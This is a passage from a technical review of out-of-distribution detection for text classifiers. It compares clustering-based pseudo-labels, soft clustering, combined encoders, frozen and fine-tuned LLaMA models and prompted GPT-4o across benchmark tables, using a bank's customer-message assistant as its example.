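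- A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into K groups. K-means, a common choice, assigns every message to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its messages, and repeats.
- Developers train the encoder further as if the clusters were classes.
- A score compares new messages with the ID messages. It can be a label-aware score with clusters in place of classes, or the density under a mixture of Gaussians, which adds up several bell curves.

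The detector is still label-blind, because nobody has sorted the messages by hand. How well it works depends on how closely the clusters match the intents.

### Learning from clusters

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, applied this idea to text. They start from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which had already been through training on pairs of sentences. They then train it on the ID texts with two losses, where γ sets the weight of the second:

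L = L_cluster + γ L_CL

The clustering loss gives each text a probability of belonging to each cluster. If h is the text's representation and μ_k is the centre of cluster k, the probability is

q_k = (1 + ‖h − μ_k‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_j (1 + ‖h − μ_j‖²)⁻¹

No human label says which cluster is right, so the method computes a target from the probabilities themselves:

p_k = (q_k² / f_k) / Σ_j (q_j² / f_j)

Here f_k is the sum of q_k over the training batch, which measures the size of the cluster. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. K-means supplies the initial centres, which move during training.

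Suppose a message about a missing card lies at squared distances of 1 and 3 from two cluster centres, which gives it probabilities of 67% and 33% of belonging to each. If the clusters are equally large, the target is 80% and 20%, so training pulls the message towards the nearer centre. If the nearer cluster is twice as large as the other, the target equals the current probabilities, so the message has no effect on training. Dividing by f_k keeps large clusters from absorbing small ones, but squaring q strengthens whatever grouping the encoder starts with, even if that grouping is wrong.

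L_CL is the label-free contrastive loss, which spreads different texts apart, while the clustering loss gathers them into groups.

Jin and colleagues score texts with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the trained representations, but when they tuned the number of Gaussians, they settled on one. A single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix ranks texts exactly as the marginal Mahalanobis distance does. The clusters are therefore used to train the encoder but not to compute the score.

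### How close do clusters come to labels?

Jin and colleagues used ROSTD, SNIPS, StackOverflow and SearchSnippets, a collection of web search snippets on eight topics. For every dataset except ROSTD, they held out some classes as OOD and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Training on the ID texts | Class labels | ROSTD | SNIPS | StackOverflow | SearchSnippets |
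|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, best likelihood score | no | 99.3 | 95.3 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| None | no | 99.8 | 94.1 | 73.1 | 82.9 |
| Masked words | no | 99.3 | 94.8 | 78.6 | 84.3 |
| Contrastive loss only | no | 97.8 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 88.1 |
| Clustering loss only | no | 98.9 | 97.2 | 50.8 | 79.0 |
| Both losses | no | 99.7 | 97.6 | 83.7 | 94.7 |
| Class labels, DistilBERT | yes | 99.6 | 97.9 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
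| Class labels, RoBERTa-large | yes | 99.8 | 98.3 | 92.0 | 97.3 |

The combined losses beat the best likelihood score on every dataset, by 0.4 points on ROSTD and 12 on SearchSnippets. On each dataset, the best likelihood score was a likelihood ratio with an ordinary pre-trained GPT-2 as the background model, so the combined losses were not compared against a weak baseline.

Jin and colleagues also explain why the scrambled-text background model of Gangal and colleagues sometimes helps. On ROSTD, the likelihood under that model correlated at −0.79 with sentence length, while the ratio of the two likelihoods correlated at only 0.01. The background model seems mainly to remove the effect of length, which developers can do without a second model by averaging the likelihood over tokens.

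According to the paper's abstract, the method is competitive with supervised detectors. With the same DistilBERT encoder, this holds on three datasets, where the scores differ by at most 0.4 points. On StackOverflow, labels add more than 8 points. At a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD questions there, the pseudo-label detector wrongly flags 36.8% of the ID questions, compared with 20.0% for the label-aware one.

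These results also compare the same encoder with no further training, with label-free training and with labelled training, a comparison missing from the studies of fine-tuning. An earlier workshop version, *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without any In-Domain Labels* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), shows that all the StackOverflow baselines without labels come from DistilBERT. On StackOverflow, labelled training raised AUROC by 19 points, while masked-word training raised it by 5.5 and the combined losses by 10.6. So about half of the apparent benefit of labels on this dataset came from training on the texts rather than from the labels themselves.

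On SearchSnippets, how much labels appear to help depends even more on the label-free task. Masked-word training raised the AUROC of RoBERTa-large by only 1.4 points, while labelled training raised it by 14.3. But DistilBERT trained with both label-free losses came within half a point of DistilBERT trained with labels. A study that uses only masked-word training as its label-free comparison can therefore greatly overstate what labels contribute.

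Pseudo-labels may do less well in practice. Jin and colleagues chose the number of clusters, γ and the number of Gaussians using validation data that included OOD texts. For the datasets with held-out classes, those texts came from the same classes as the OOD texts in the test set. A bank with no OOD examples could not tune its detector this way. The label-aware detector also uses a different score, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the encoder. All four datasets test new intents or topics, so they don't show whether pseudo-labels can hide a change of source, as class labels can.

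### When clusters don't match the classes

Developers without labels don't know how many classes their texts contain. Jin and colleagues found that 14 clusters worked best on ROSTD, which has 12 intents, and 17 on StackOverflow, where 13 or 14 classes were ID. On SearchSnippets, which has 6 topics, 30 clusters worked best.

Using too many clusters may do little harm. If the bank's "lost card" messages form one cluster about theft and another about cards left in cash machines, both still contain only ID texts. The split may even help if OOD messages lie in the gap between them. Using too few clusters is riskier in principle, because merging two intents can close a gap where an OOD message would have stood out. However, Podolskiy and colleagues found no harm from merging ROSTD's 12 intents into 3, so the effect depends on which classes are merged.

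The more serious problem arises when the clusters follow a different distinction from the classes. Suppose the algorithm groups the bank's messages by topic, so that reports of lost cards share a cluster with requests to raise a card's limit. If the bank doesn't support questions about card designs, those questions are OOD but will probably fall into the same cluster. Training would then pull the in-distribution messages about cards together using features that the OOD questions share. The same clusters would still help to detect a question about medicines, because it differs in topic. Yang, Yu and Desell's theorem describes the extreme case, in which the training task carries no information about the classes.

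Clustering can fail badly on StackOverflow, whose questions are only about ten words long. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best clustering algorithm matched 51% of the true categories. With the clustering loss alone, AUROC fell from 73.1% to 50.8%, which is about chance. Adding the contrastive loss raised it to 83.7%, perhaps because that loss keeps texts distinct even when the clusters are wrong. Jin and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to poor clustering and the difficulty of the dataset, but they don't measure how well their own clusters match the categories.

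One possible remedy is to give each text several pseudo-labels. *LUMI* (2025), a method for grouping search requests by intent, uses a language model to write the labels and treats texts that share more of them as more similar. *LUMI* argues that refining a representation towards a single label can be unstable, but it doesn't test OOD detection.

### The same idea on images

Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen's *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* clusters images with SCAN, which learns image features with a contrastive loss and then trains a classifier to put each image in the same cluster as its nearest neighbours. A separate pre-trained network then learns to predict these clusters with ordinary cross-entropy. The OOD score is the distance to the nearest training image.

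Better clusters made detection much better. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, a pre-trained ResNet-152 had an AUROC of 86.5%. Training it on K-means clusters raised this only to 87.3%, but training it on SCAN's clusters raised it to 93.3%. Running SCAN inside the pre-trained network gave 89.3%. The researchers think the network then loses useful features while SCAN is still forming the clusters.

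With a stronger pre-trained network, the method reached 96.7%, against 98.4% for a similar method that used the true labels. SCAN's clusters matched 88.3% of those labels. The small gap between the two methods is encouraging, but CIFAR-10's classes are easier to separate without labels than a bank's intents. The pre-trained network had also learned from a large collection of labelled photographs, so human labels contributed indirectly to the result.

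The number of clusters mattered little in one test. With 30 known classes of photographs as ID and pictures of birds as OOD, AUROC was 99.1% with 10 clusters, 98.3% with 20 and 98.9% with 30, compared with 93.8% without this training. Unequal classes may cause more trouble, because SCAN tries to make its clusters the same size. A bank may receive a thousand messages about lost cards for every one about inheriting an account, and equal clusters would split the lost-card messages and merge the inheritance messages with those on another topic.

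Clusters add less when the label-free training already works well. *Cluster-aware Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection* (Chen, Gui and Fan, 2023) added K-means clusters to a contrastive loss, and AUROC on the same pair of datasets rose from 90.5% to 91.2%.

### Soft clustering, with and without labels

Clusters can also be used for scoring instead of training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) represents each text as a weighted mixture of several nearby cluster centres. Its method, NNK-Means, finds the centres and non-negative weights that reconstruct the ID texts as closely as possible. The OOD score is the error in reconstructing a new text from these centres.

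In a simplified example with centres at (2, 0) and (0, 2), a message at (1, 1) is half of one centre plus half of the other, so its error is zero. Weights can't be negative, so the closest mixture to a message at (−1, −1) is the origin, which gives a squared error of 2. Since mixtures cover the space between centres, the method needs to store less than kNN. On CLINC150, it kept 2,000 centres instead of 15,000 training texts, and one version computed the scores about 11 times faster.

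NNK-Means itself needs no labels, but most of the results that Gulati and colleagues call "label-blind" come from an encoder they fine-tuned on class labels, so those detectors are label-aware in this report's terms. The table shows AUROC (%) separately for the two cases on 20 Newsgroups, with different shares of the 20 classes as ID.

| Encoder | Score | 25% ID | 50% ID | 75% ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
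| Pre-trained | kNN | 71.8 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| Pre-trained | NNK-Means | 75.5 | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| Pre-trained | NNK-Means for each class | 75.1 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuned with labels | kNN | 78.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Fine-tuned with labels | NNK-Means | 79.2 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Fine-tuned with labels | NNK-Means for each class | 79.3 | 82.0 | 83.1 |

Only the first two rows use no class labels. In those rows, soft clustering improves on kNN by 2 to 4 points, but the advantage disappears when the encoder is trained with labels. Learning separate centres for each class changes AUROC by at most about one point with either encoder. Training the encoder with labels matters far more, and its benefit to NNK-Means grows from 4 points with five known classes to 13 with fifteen.

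Like Jin and colleagues, Gulati and colleagues used OOD texts for tuning. They chose the number of centres by AUROC on validation data that included the held-out classes.

### Few labels and wrong labels

A bank might have labels for only some of its messages. When Zhou, Liu and Qiu halved the number of labelled texts for each CLINC150 intent, F1 fell by less than a point, so labelling a sample may be enough. The labelled sample could also guide the clustering of the remaining messages. *A Clustering Framework for Unsupervised and Semi-supervised New Intent Discovery* (2023) does this with labels for 10% of the texts from known intents, and reports that earlier methods for finding new intents perform much worse without labels.

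Human labels can also be wrong. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors on image classifiers trained with unreliable labels, such as those from crowd workers or web pages. The detectors struggled to separate OOD images from ID images that the classifier got wrong. A bank's detector with this weakness would send many ordinary messages to a human along with the OOD ones.

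Existing remedies for wrong labels may not fix this. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) found that combining a training method designed for noisy labels with an existing OOD detector was not enough. It proposes correcting the loss for label errors and separating the main structure of the features from sparse noise.

Pseudo-labels are also noisy, but their errors are systematic. A clustering algorithm tends to make the same mistake for every message of a certain kind, whereas a tired annotator may mislabel messages more or less at random. Results on random label errors may therefore be a poor guide to how many wrong pseudo-labels a detector can tolerate.

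### Averaging two encoders

Developers with labels face a different choice, because fine-tuning improves the detection of new classes but worsens the detection of new sources. Chen and colleagues avoid choosing by using both encoders. Their score, GNOME, computes the Mahalanobis distance d_pre with the pre-trained encoder and d_ft with the fine-tuned one, puts both on a common scale, and averages them:

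GNOME = ½ [ (d_pre − m_pre)/s_pre + (d_ft − m_ft)/s_ft ]

m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each distance over ID validation texts, so the method needs no OOD examples. With this sign convention, a high value indicates OOD.

Suppose the bank's ID messages have a mean distance of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 with the pre-trained encoder, and a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40 with the fine-tuned one. The table compares an ordinary message, a long email about a lost card and a short question about mortgages.

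| Message | d_pre | d_ft | Plain average | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 50 | 240 | 145 | 0.5 |
| Long email, known intent | 70 | 180 | 125 | 1.75 |
| Mortgage question, new intent | 52 | 360 | 206 | 2.2 |

The plain average ranks the email as more typical than the ordinary message, because the fine-tuned distances vary over a wider range and largely determine the average. After standardisation, both OOD messages score as clearly less typical than the ordinary one, although each has a normal distance under one of the encoders.

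Chen and colleagues tested GNOME on the same eight dataset pairs as before and on the cross-task pairs. The table shows average FPR95 in percent, and the overall figure covers the eight pairs.

| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift | Overall | Cross-task shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained encoder | 29.9 | 70.7 | 50.3 | 17.9 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 81.0 | 33.9 | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| GNOME | 36.9 | 36.1 | 36.5 | 13.0 |
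| GNOME without standardisation | 44.0 | 33.3 | 38.7 | 20.5 |

GNOME scores 7 points below the better encoder under background shift and 2 points below it under semantic shift, but it avoids the large failures of both encoders. On cross-task pairs, where class and source change together, it beats both. Leaving out standardisation slightly improves detection of new classes but worsens detection in the other two settings by about 7 points each, as expected if the fine-tuned distances dominate.

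GNOME's results on some datasets are still weaker than its averages suggest. With Wikipedia comments as ID, it accepts 85.9% of tweets as ID, and on the two news datasets it accepts about 64% of articles from unseen classes. Averaging the two encoders' scores cannot help much when neither encoder separates ID from OOD texts.

GNOME also requires a second pass through an encoder for every message. Two fine-tuned encoders with different random seeds take the same computing time, but their combined overall FPR95 was 56.1%, and using five only lowered it to 55.4%, so GNOME's benefit comes from combining encoders with different weaknesses. For new classes, however, the two fine-tuned encoders beat GNOME with an FPR95 of 30.8%, so a bank that expects only new intents would do better with them.

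The second pass helps less when the pre-trained encoder gives a better representation. With token vectors averaged over the first and last layers, overall FPR95 was 41.8% for the pre-trained encoder alone and 35.9% for GNOME, so the gain from combining fell from 14 points to 6.

GNOME combines pre-trained and fine-tuned features, but both of its distances use class means. Its pre-trained half therefore also uses labels, so GNOME doesn't strictly combine a label-blind detector with a label-aware one. Chen and colleagues report similar results from combining two kNN scores, with a pre-trained half that is label-blind. A version without class labels could pair the pre-trained encoder with one trained on pseudo-labels, but neither they nor Jin and colleagues tried it.

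Stronger pre-trained encoders might make the fine-tuned encoder in a combined detector unnecessary. Barkley and colleagues tested label-blind detectors on frozen image encoders, with CIFAR-100 as ID and the similar photographs of CIFAR-10 as OOD. With DINOv3, a recent encoder, one detector reached an AUROC of 94.3%, close to the scores of networks fine-tuned with labels. Fine-tuning has helped text detectors most when new classes resemble the known ones, so a similar result for text would remove much of the reason to combine two encoders.

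## Do large language models change the answer?

Developers can build a detector on a large language model (LLM) in three ways. They can use the model as a frozen encoder and measure how far a new text lies from the ID texts, which requires no class labels. They can fine-tune it on labelled ID texts, as they would a smaller encoder. Or they can prompt it with the class names and the new text to pick a class or answer that none fits.

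The prompt uses label information without any labelled examples. Suppose the bank has decided that its assistant will handle lost cards, balances and transfers, but has no customer messages yet. The developers can specify what counts as ID with those three names, which they couldn't do with a log of unlabelled messages. If they add sample messages under each name, the detector becomes label-aware in the usual sense.

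### Frozen and fine-tuned LLaMA models

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 billion for RoBERTa-base, the encoder in many of the earlier experiments. They represented each text by the vector of its last token, because LLaMA processes text from left to right and only that vector can reflect the whole text. One of their scores, cosine distance, comes from Zhou, Liu and Chen and measures the angle to the nearest stored ID text. It is therefore a kNN score with k = 1 and needs no labels.

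Their "far-OOD" tests are cross-task shifts, with SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as ID. At every size, the frozen models had an AUROC of at least 99% with both cosine and Mahalanobis distance, and accepted fewer than 1% of the OOD texts. The "near-OOD" tests are semantic shifts within the banking and travel requests of CLINC150, with half the intents in each domain as ID and the other half OOD. The table gives the results, in percent, with cosine distance.

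| LLaMA model | Banking, AUROC | Banking, FPR95 | Travel, AUROC | Travel, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, frozen | 89.1 | 58.7 | 88.7 | 73.8 |
| 13 billion, frozen | 90.3 | 51.4 | 92.2 | 73.0 |
| 30 billion, frozen | 91.0 | 42.4 | 92.8 | 52.3 |
| 65 billion, frozen | 95.6 | 20.0 | 97.6 | 7.6 |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned with labels | 96.4 | 14.7 | 97.8 | 4.9 |

Moving from 7 to 65 billion parameters raised AUROC almost as much as fine-tuning the smallest model on labels. A larger encoder can therefore largely make up for missing labels, but the bank would have to run a model nine times the size for every message. Liu, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned only the smallest model, so their results don't show whether labels would still help the largest. They also didn't train any model on the ID texts without labels, so part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from exposure to the texts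 rather than the labels.

Fine-tuning did little harm to detection in the cross-task tests. With 20 Newsgroups as ID and cosine distance, FPR95 rose only from 0% to 0.7%, whereas fine-tuning RoBERTa on the same posts had raised it much more. Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute this to generative fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the class name after the text instead of adding a new classification layer. When they tried both methods on SST-2, detection degraded less with generative fine-tuning.

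Their use of low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer, may also have limited the harm. Keeping RoBERTa close to its starting point reduced the damage from fine-tuning but did not eliminate it.

The study doesn't test background shift, where labels harmed RoBERTa most. It leaves out IMDB when SST-2 is the ID dataset because both datasets concern sentiment. A fine-tuned LLaMA might still mistake long film reviews for short ones.

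### Is cosine distance the best score?

Liu, Zhan and colleagues conclude that cosine distance outperforms the other scores, but its advantage over Mahalanobis distance is small and inconsistent when data is plentiful. With the frozen 13-billion-parameter model on travel requests, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 92.2% for cosine distance.

Cosine distance clearly outperforms Mahalanobis distance when labelled texts are scarce. After fine-tuning on one banking text per intent, cosine distance reached an AUROC of 90.5%, while Mahalanobis distance stayed at 50% because the spread within a class can't be estimated from a single text. With ten texts per intent, cosine distance reached 96.8% and Mahalanobis distance 93.7%.

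Softmax and energy scores depend on the probabilities of the class names, and a frozen model often fails to produce those names. On SST-2, the energy score had an AUROC of 36.8% with the frozen 7-billion-parameter model and 96.1% after fine-tuning.

The researchers explain the success of cosine distance by how widely LLaMA's vectors spread out. They measure the average cosine similarity between different texts:

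anisotropy = | (1/(n² − n)) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(z_i, z_j) |

Here z_i is the vector for text i, and n is the number of texts. A value near 1 means all the vectors point in almost the same direction. On CLINC150, the value was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large.

A narrow spread doesn't by itself prevent detection. If ID texts have a similarity of 0.9995 to their nearest neighbour and OOD texts 0.9990, the score still ranks them perfectly. With newsgroup posts as ID, cosine distance had an AUROC of 99.8% on both frozen models, even though they differ in anisotropy. On SST-2, however, RoBERTa-large reached only 91.9%, compared with 99.0% for LLaMA-7B.

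Fine-tuned LLaMA also distinguished similar intents better than fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. On the banking requests, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 95.8% with LLaMA and 82.1% with RoBERTa. When bank balances were ID and bills were OOD, RoBERTa accepted most questions about bills, such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA rejected most of them but accepted "what is the balance on my bills".

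A later study, *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker results for cosine distance. It used a frozen 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and reported AUROCs of 53.4% and 63.6% on CLINC150 banking and travel requests. The two studies may have divided the intents or computed the cosine score differently, but a developer still can't assume that a frozen model of this size will separate new intents well.

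### Detecting a paraphrase instead of a new intent

Li and colleagues also tested whether distances in frozen LLMs depend on a message's intent or its wording. They used 38 intents from Banking77, a set of bank queries, as ID. One test set contained queries from the remaining 39 intents, and the other contained 500 queries with known intents that another language model had paraphrased. They set each threshold to accept about 95% of ordinary ID queries.

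| Score | New intents, AUROC | New intents, rejected | Paraphrases, AUROC | Paraphrases, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 70% | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| kNN | 60% | 9% | 95% | 73% |

Both scores reject far more paraphrases of supported requests than requests the bank doesn't support. If customers began polishing their messages with a writing assistant, a detector like this could send most of those messages to a human while letting most unsupported requests through. The two tests may use different layers of the model, because the researchers chose the layer with different OOD examples each time. But the gap is very large, and the pre-trained RoBERTa showed the same weakness.

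The main detector in *SCOPE* is a linear classifier trained on OOD examples, so its results don't show what a developer could achieve with ID texts alone. Its results also vary greatly between tests. On Banking77, its AUROC is 95.8% in the main comparison, but the same kind of linear classifier reaches only 45% in the test on new intents above.

### What label-free benchmarks count as an anomaly

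Several benchmarks pair embeddings from language models with detectors that need no labels, but many of their "anomalies" aren't texts from unseen classes. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses spam, fake news and offensive messages. A fake article about COVID-19 may have the same topic as a genuine one, and a spam message may mention a bank transfer. A detector that flags these texts is responding to their style or content, which doesn't show that it could recognise an unsupported intent.

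Cao and colleagues combined eight embedding models with eight detectors. They reduced the anomalies to about 3–5% of each dataset and left them in the data used to fit the detector, as might happen with a log nobody has checked. The table gives the AUROC of the best combination they highlight for each dataset.

The last column comes from *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2026), in which Liu, Yan and colleagues combined three OpenAI embeddings. They trained only on normal texts, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

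| Anomalies | Best single embedding, TAD-Bench | Three embeddings combined |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 96.4% | 99.0% |
| COVID-19 fake news | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Spam text messages | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| False statements (LIAR2) | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Hate speech | 64.2% | 73.8% |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 55.9% | 63.6% |

On email spam, the small encoder MiniLM reached 96.3%, almost as high as the best OpenAI embedding. Spam often contains links, odd spellings or repeated phrases, which even a small encoder can represent. Offensive messages are harder because their meaning may depend on context or sarcasm. The OLID dataset contains only 21 anomalies, so small differences in scores on it mean little.

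Cao and colleagues found that kNN and a related neighbour-based method were the most dependable detectors with default settings. But the best combination of embedding and detector varied by dataset, so a bank without examples of anomalies couldn't know in advance which to use.

Liu, Yan and colleagues try to avoid that choice by using several embeddings together. For each embedding k, a small network learns to compress and reconstruct the vectors of normal texts. A contrastive loss also trains the compressed vectors of the same text to match across embeddings. The anomaly score adds up the reconstruction error r_k and the mismatch with the other embeddings m_k:

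s(x) = Σ_k w_k (α r_k + β m_k)

Here α and β set the importance of the two parts, and another network chooses the weights w_k for each text. With three OpenAI embeddings, the method outperformed the strongest single-embedding OpenAI detector on nine of ten datasets. Apart from spam text messages, the largest gain was on a news dataset, where AUROC rose from 85.8% to 96.6%.

Matching the embeddings produced most of the benefit. Without it, AUROC on film reviews fell from 83.8% to 65.9%. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones changed the results by at most about half a point in the reported tests. Using more varied embeddings didn't reliably help either. A mixture of OpenAI, BERT, Qwen and Llama embeddings had an AUROC of 48.9% on the offensive tweets. On spam text messages, DATE, which uses no pre-trained embedding, beat every version with 96.7%.

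### New topics are easier than new sentiments

*Text-ADBench* includes some tests with unseen classes. In one, a single DBPedia class is normal and four other classes are anomalies. In two more tests, positive film reviews are normal and negative ones are anomalies. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over ten detectors, with each text represented by the mean of its token vectors. The LLaMA-2 models have 7 billion parameters and differ in how researchers adapted them to produce embeddings.

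| Embedding | DBPedia topics | SST-2 sentiment | IMDB sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.9 | 54.3 | 45.4 |
| LLaMA-2, masked-word training | 74.5 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| LLaMA-2, also contrastive training without labels | 91.2 | 62.9 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA-2, also contrastive training with labelled pairs | 97.2 | 71.4 | 53.4 |

A larger model is therefore not enough. LLaMA-2 did worse than BERT on the topics until it had contrastive training, which directly shapes the vector for a whole text. The human labels in the last row don't come from the ID texts, but they may still contribute to a detector that appears to use no labels.

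Sentiment remains difficult even with the best embeddings. The highest average AUROC on IMDB across all 33 embeddings was 56.5%. Positive and negative film reviews share most of their vocabulary and subject matter, and an unlabelled set of positive reviews doesn't show that sentiment is the property that matters. One possible explanation is the label blindness described by Yang, Yu and Desell.

How developers combine token vectors into one can matter as much as which model they choose. For LLaMA-3 with label-free contrastive training, using the last token instead of the mean lowered AUROC on one DBPedia test from 94.8% to 75.4%. For LLaMA-2 with the same training, the same change raised AUROC on another DBPedia test from 78.2% to 92.7%. Neural network detectors did no better on these embeddings than simpler methods such as kNN.

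These tests can't measure how much ID labels would add. In most of them, the normal texts all belong to one class, so a label-aware detector has no differences between classes to learn. In contrast, the bank has many known intents.

### Giving the model the class names

In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) tested GPT-4o on six datasets with prompts that name the known intents, treating half of the intents in each dataset as OOD. CLINC150, Banking77 and DSTC Finance, which has 38 intents, are public. The other three are private collections of customer requests in banking, insurance and telecommunications, with about 5 to 10 training texts per intent.

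In the simplest prompt, each intent is a function that GPT-4o can call, and an extra function called "fallback" stands for OOD. The settings force the model to choose one function, so its answer always has a usable format. Sali and Toraman compared ten methods:

- a small pre-trained encoder with a classification layer trained on labels, which rejects a text if its highest class probability is below 0.9;
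- two prompts with intent names only, one listing every intent and the other only the five whose names are most similar to the text;
- four prompts that add up to 10 or 45 labelled examples per intent, again with all the intents or only the closest five;
- three hybrids, in which the small classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o checks it.

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for detecting OOD texts. The prompts in the second and third rows list every intent, and the hybrid is the "contrastive" version described below.

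| Method | Banking77 | CLINC150 | DSTC Finance | Private banking | Private insurance | Private telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | 61.1 | 70.4 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.1 |
| Names only | 71.6 | 84.5 | 90.4 | 77.5 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| Names and 10 examples | 68.9 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| Hybrid | 80.2 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 |

With no labelled texts, the prompt beat the trained classifier on five of the six datasets. The public datasets may have been in GPT-4o's training data, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because the names-only prompt averaged 82.2% on them and 81.1% on the private datasets, which are much less likely to have been included.

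However, the small classifier is a weak baseline. Its threshold is fixed at 0.9, and a stricter one would have caught more than the 42.5% of OOD texts it detected on Banking77, but would also have rejected more ID texts. Sali and Toraman didn't test kNN or Mahalanobis distance, so their results don't show whether a prompted LLM outperforms a good distance-based detector.

Labelled examples helped GPT-4o choose the right known intent more than they helped it reject unknown ones. On Banking77, ten examples per intent raised F1 on the known intents from 77.2% to 90.6% but lowered the share of OOD texts detected from 66.0% to 54.9%. The examples may have made each intent look broader than its name suggested. On CLINC150, adding examples improved both results.

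The names can also mislead. If the bank calls an intent "card", the name doesn't make clear whether the intent includes questions about card designs. Sali and Toraman suspect that unclear names in their private datasets affected the results.

### More intents, and a smaller question

A prompt with more intents is longer and gives the model more chances to find a plausible but wrong match. To measure the effect, Sali and Toraman kept a quarter of the CLINC150 intents as OOD and increased the number of known intents from 37 to 112. When the prompt gave only intent names, the share of OOD texts that GPT-4o detected fell from 87.4% to 78.7%. With ten examples per intent, it fell from 91.0% to 78.1%.

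F1 for telling ID from OOD also fell, from 87.6% to 78.6% with names only, but part of that drop may come from a higher ratio of ID to OOD texts. A detector that catches 90% of OOD texts and wrongly flags 10% of ID texts has an F1 on OOD texts of 90% when there are equal numbers of both. With three times as many ID texts, false alarms triple and F1 falls to 82%, even though the detector's error rates on ID and OOD texts haven't changed.

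The hybrid narrows the LLM's task to checking the intent that a small classifier proposes. If a customer asks to put a photograph on a card and the classifier proposes "lost card", GPT-4o sees up to 45 examples of that intent and decides whether the request belongs with them. The contrastive version also shows examples of the classifier's second and third choices. With the basic hybrid prompt, the share of OOD texts detected fell only from 97.9% to 94.9% as the number of intents grew.

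A hybrid achieved the highest F1 on OOD texts for all six datasets. It also made the choice of LLM less important. On CLINC150 with names only, F1 was 83.9% for GPT-4o, 67.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 66.7% for Llama 3.1 70B. With the basic hybrid prompt, all three scored between 95.4% and 96.2%. The hybrid prompts also contain step-by-step instructions and worked examples, so the narrower question may not explain all of the improvement.

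A prompted LLM normally returns a verdict rather than a score, so developers can't move a threshold to trade missed OOD texts against false alarms. They can change the prompt's wording instead. On Banking77, a more sceptical hybrid prompt raised the share of OOD texts detected from 62.7% to 84.0% but lowered F1 on known intents from 93.0% to 89.7%. Rewording gives less precise control than a threshold, and every new wording needs testing.

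In *Text Meets Topology*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) gave two LLMs only the names of the known categories. They faced the same limitation, so they could compare each LLM's false-positive rate with their own detector's only at the share of correct detections that the LLM reached. On research papers, the rates were 34.9% for GPT-4o mini and 25.3% for their detector. But their detector also used links between the papers, so the difference doesn't show how prompting compares with other methods on text alone.

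The hybrid is label-aware, and it sends every message to an LLM even when the classifier is almost certain. Sali and Toraman suggest calling the LLM only when the classifier is uncertain. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) develops this idea with a fine-tuned LLM.

All these prompt results come from older models, and there seems to be no comparable published test of current ones. Earlier progress was fast. Sali and Toraman compare GPT-4o's 71.6% on Banking77 with the 33.8% that *Beyond the Known* (2024) reported for GPT-3.5, although the prompts and choice of intents differed. Current models probably do better than GPT-4o, but errors in Banking77's labels may hide some of the improvement.

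## How are comparisons reported, and which can be trusted?

There is no standard benchmark for comparing text detectors with and without class labels. Lang and colleagues surveyed the field but left comparative experiments to future work, and Wu and colleagues note that earlier label-free studies used different benchmarks and did not compare their methods directly. Developers therefore have to compare results from papers that differ in test texts, metrics, encoders and tuning, and any of these differences can change which detector performs best.

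### Four ways to build a test

Lang and colleagues list three sources of OOD test texts: other datasets, held-out classes of the same dataset, and texts that crowd workers write or mark as OOD. Studies of anomaly detection use a fourth protocol, which treats one class as ID and all the others as OOD.

| Protocol | Example | How OOD texts usually differ | Detectors with an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
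| Two datasets | newsgroup posts against RTE | source, style, length, often topic | pre-trained encoders and language models |
| Held-out classes | some News Category classes against the rest | class | encoders fine-tuned with labels |
| Purpose-built queries | CLINC150, ROSTD | intent | encoders fine-tuned with labels |
| One class against the rest | one AG News topic against the other three | topic | label-blind detectors, by default |

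When the ID and OOD texts come from different datasets, a detector can succeed without any information about the classes. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier, using only word counts, on 80% of the ID and OOD test texts from each pair of datasets and tested it on the rest. Its AUROC was at least 96.7% on all 12 background-shift pairs in their main comparison. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, but any detector that retains information about vocabulary or length has plenty of clues for separating these pairs.

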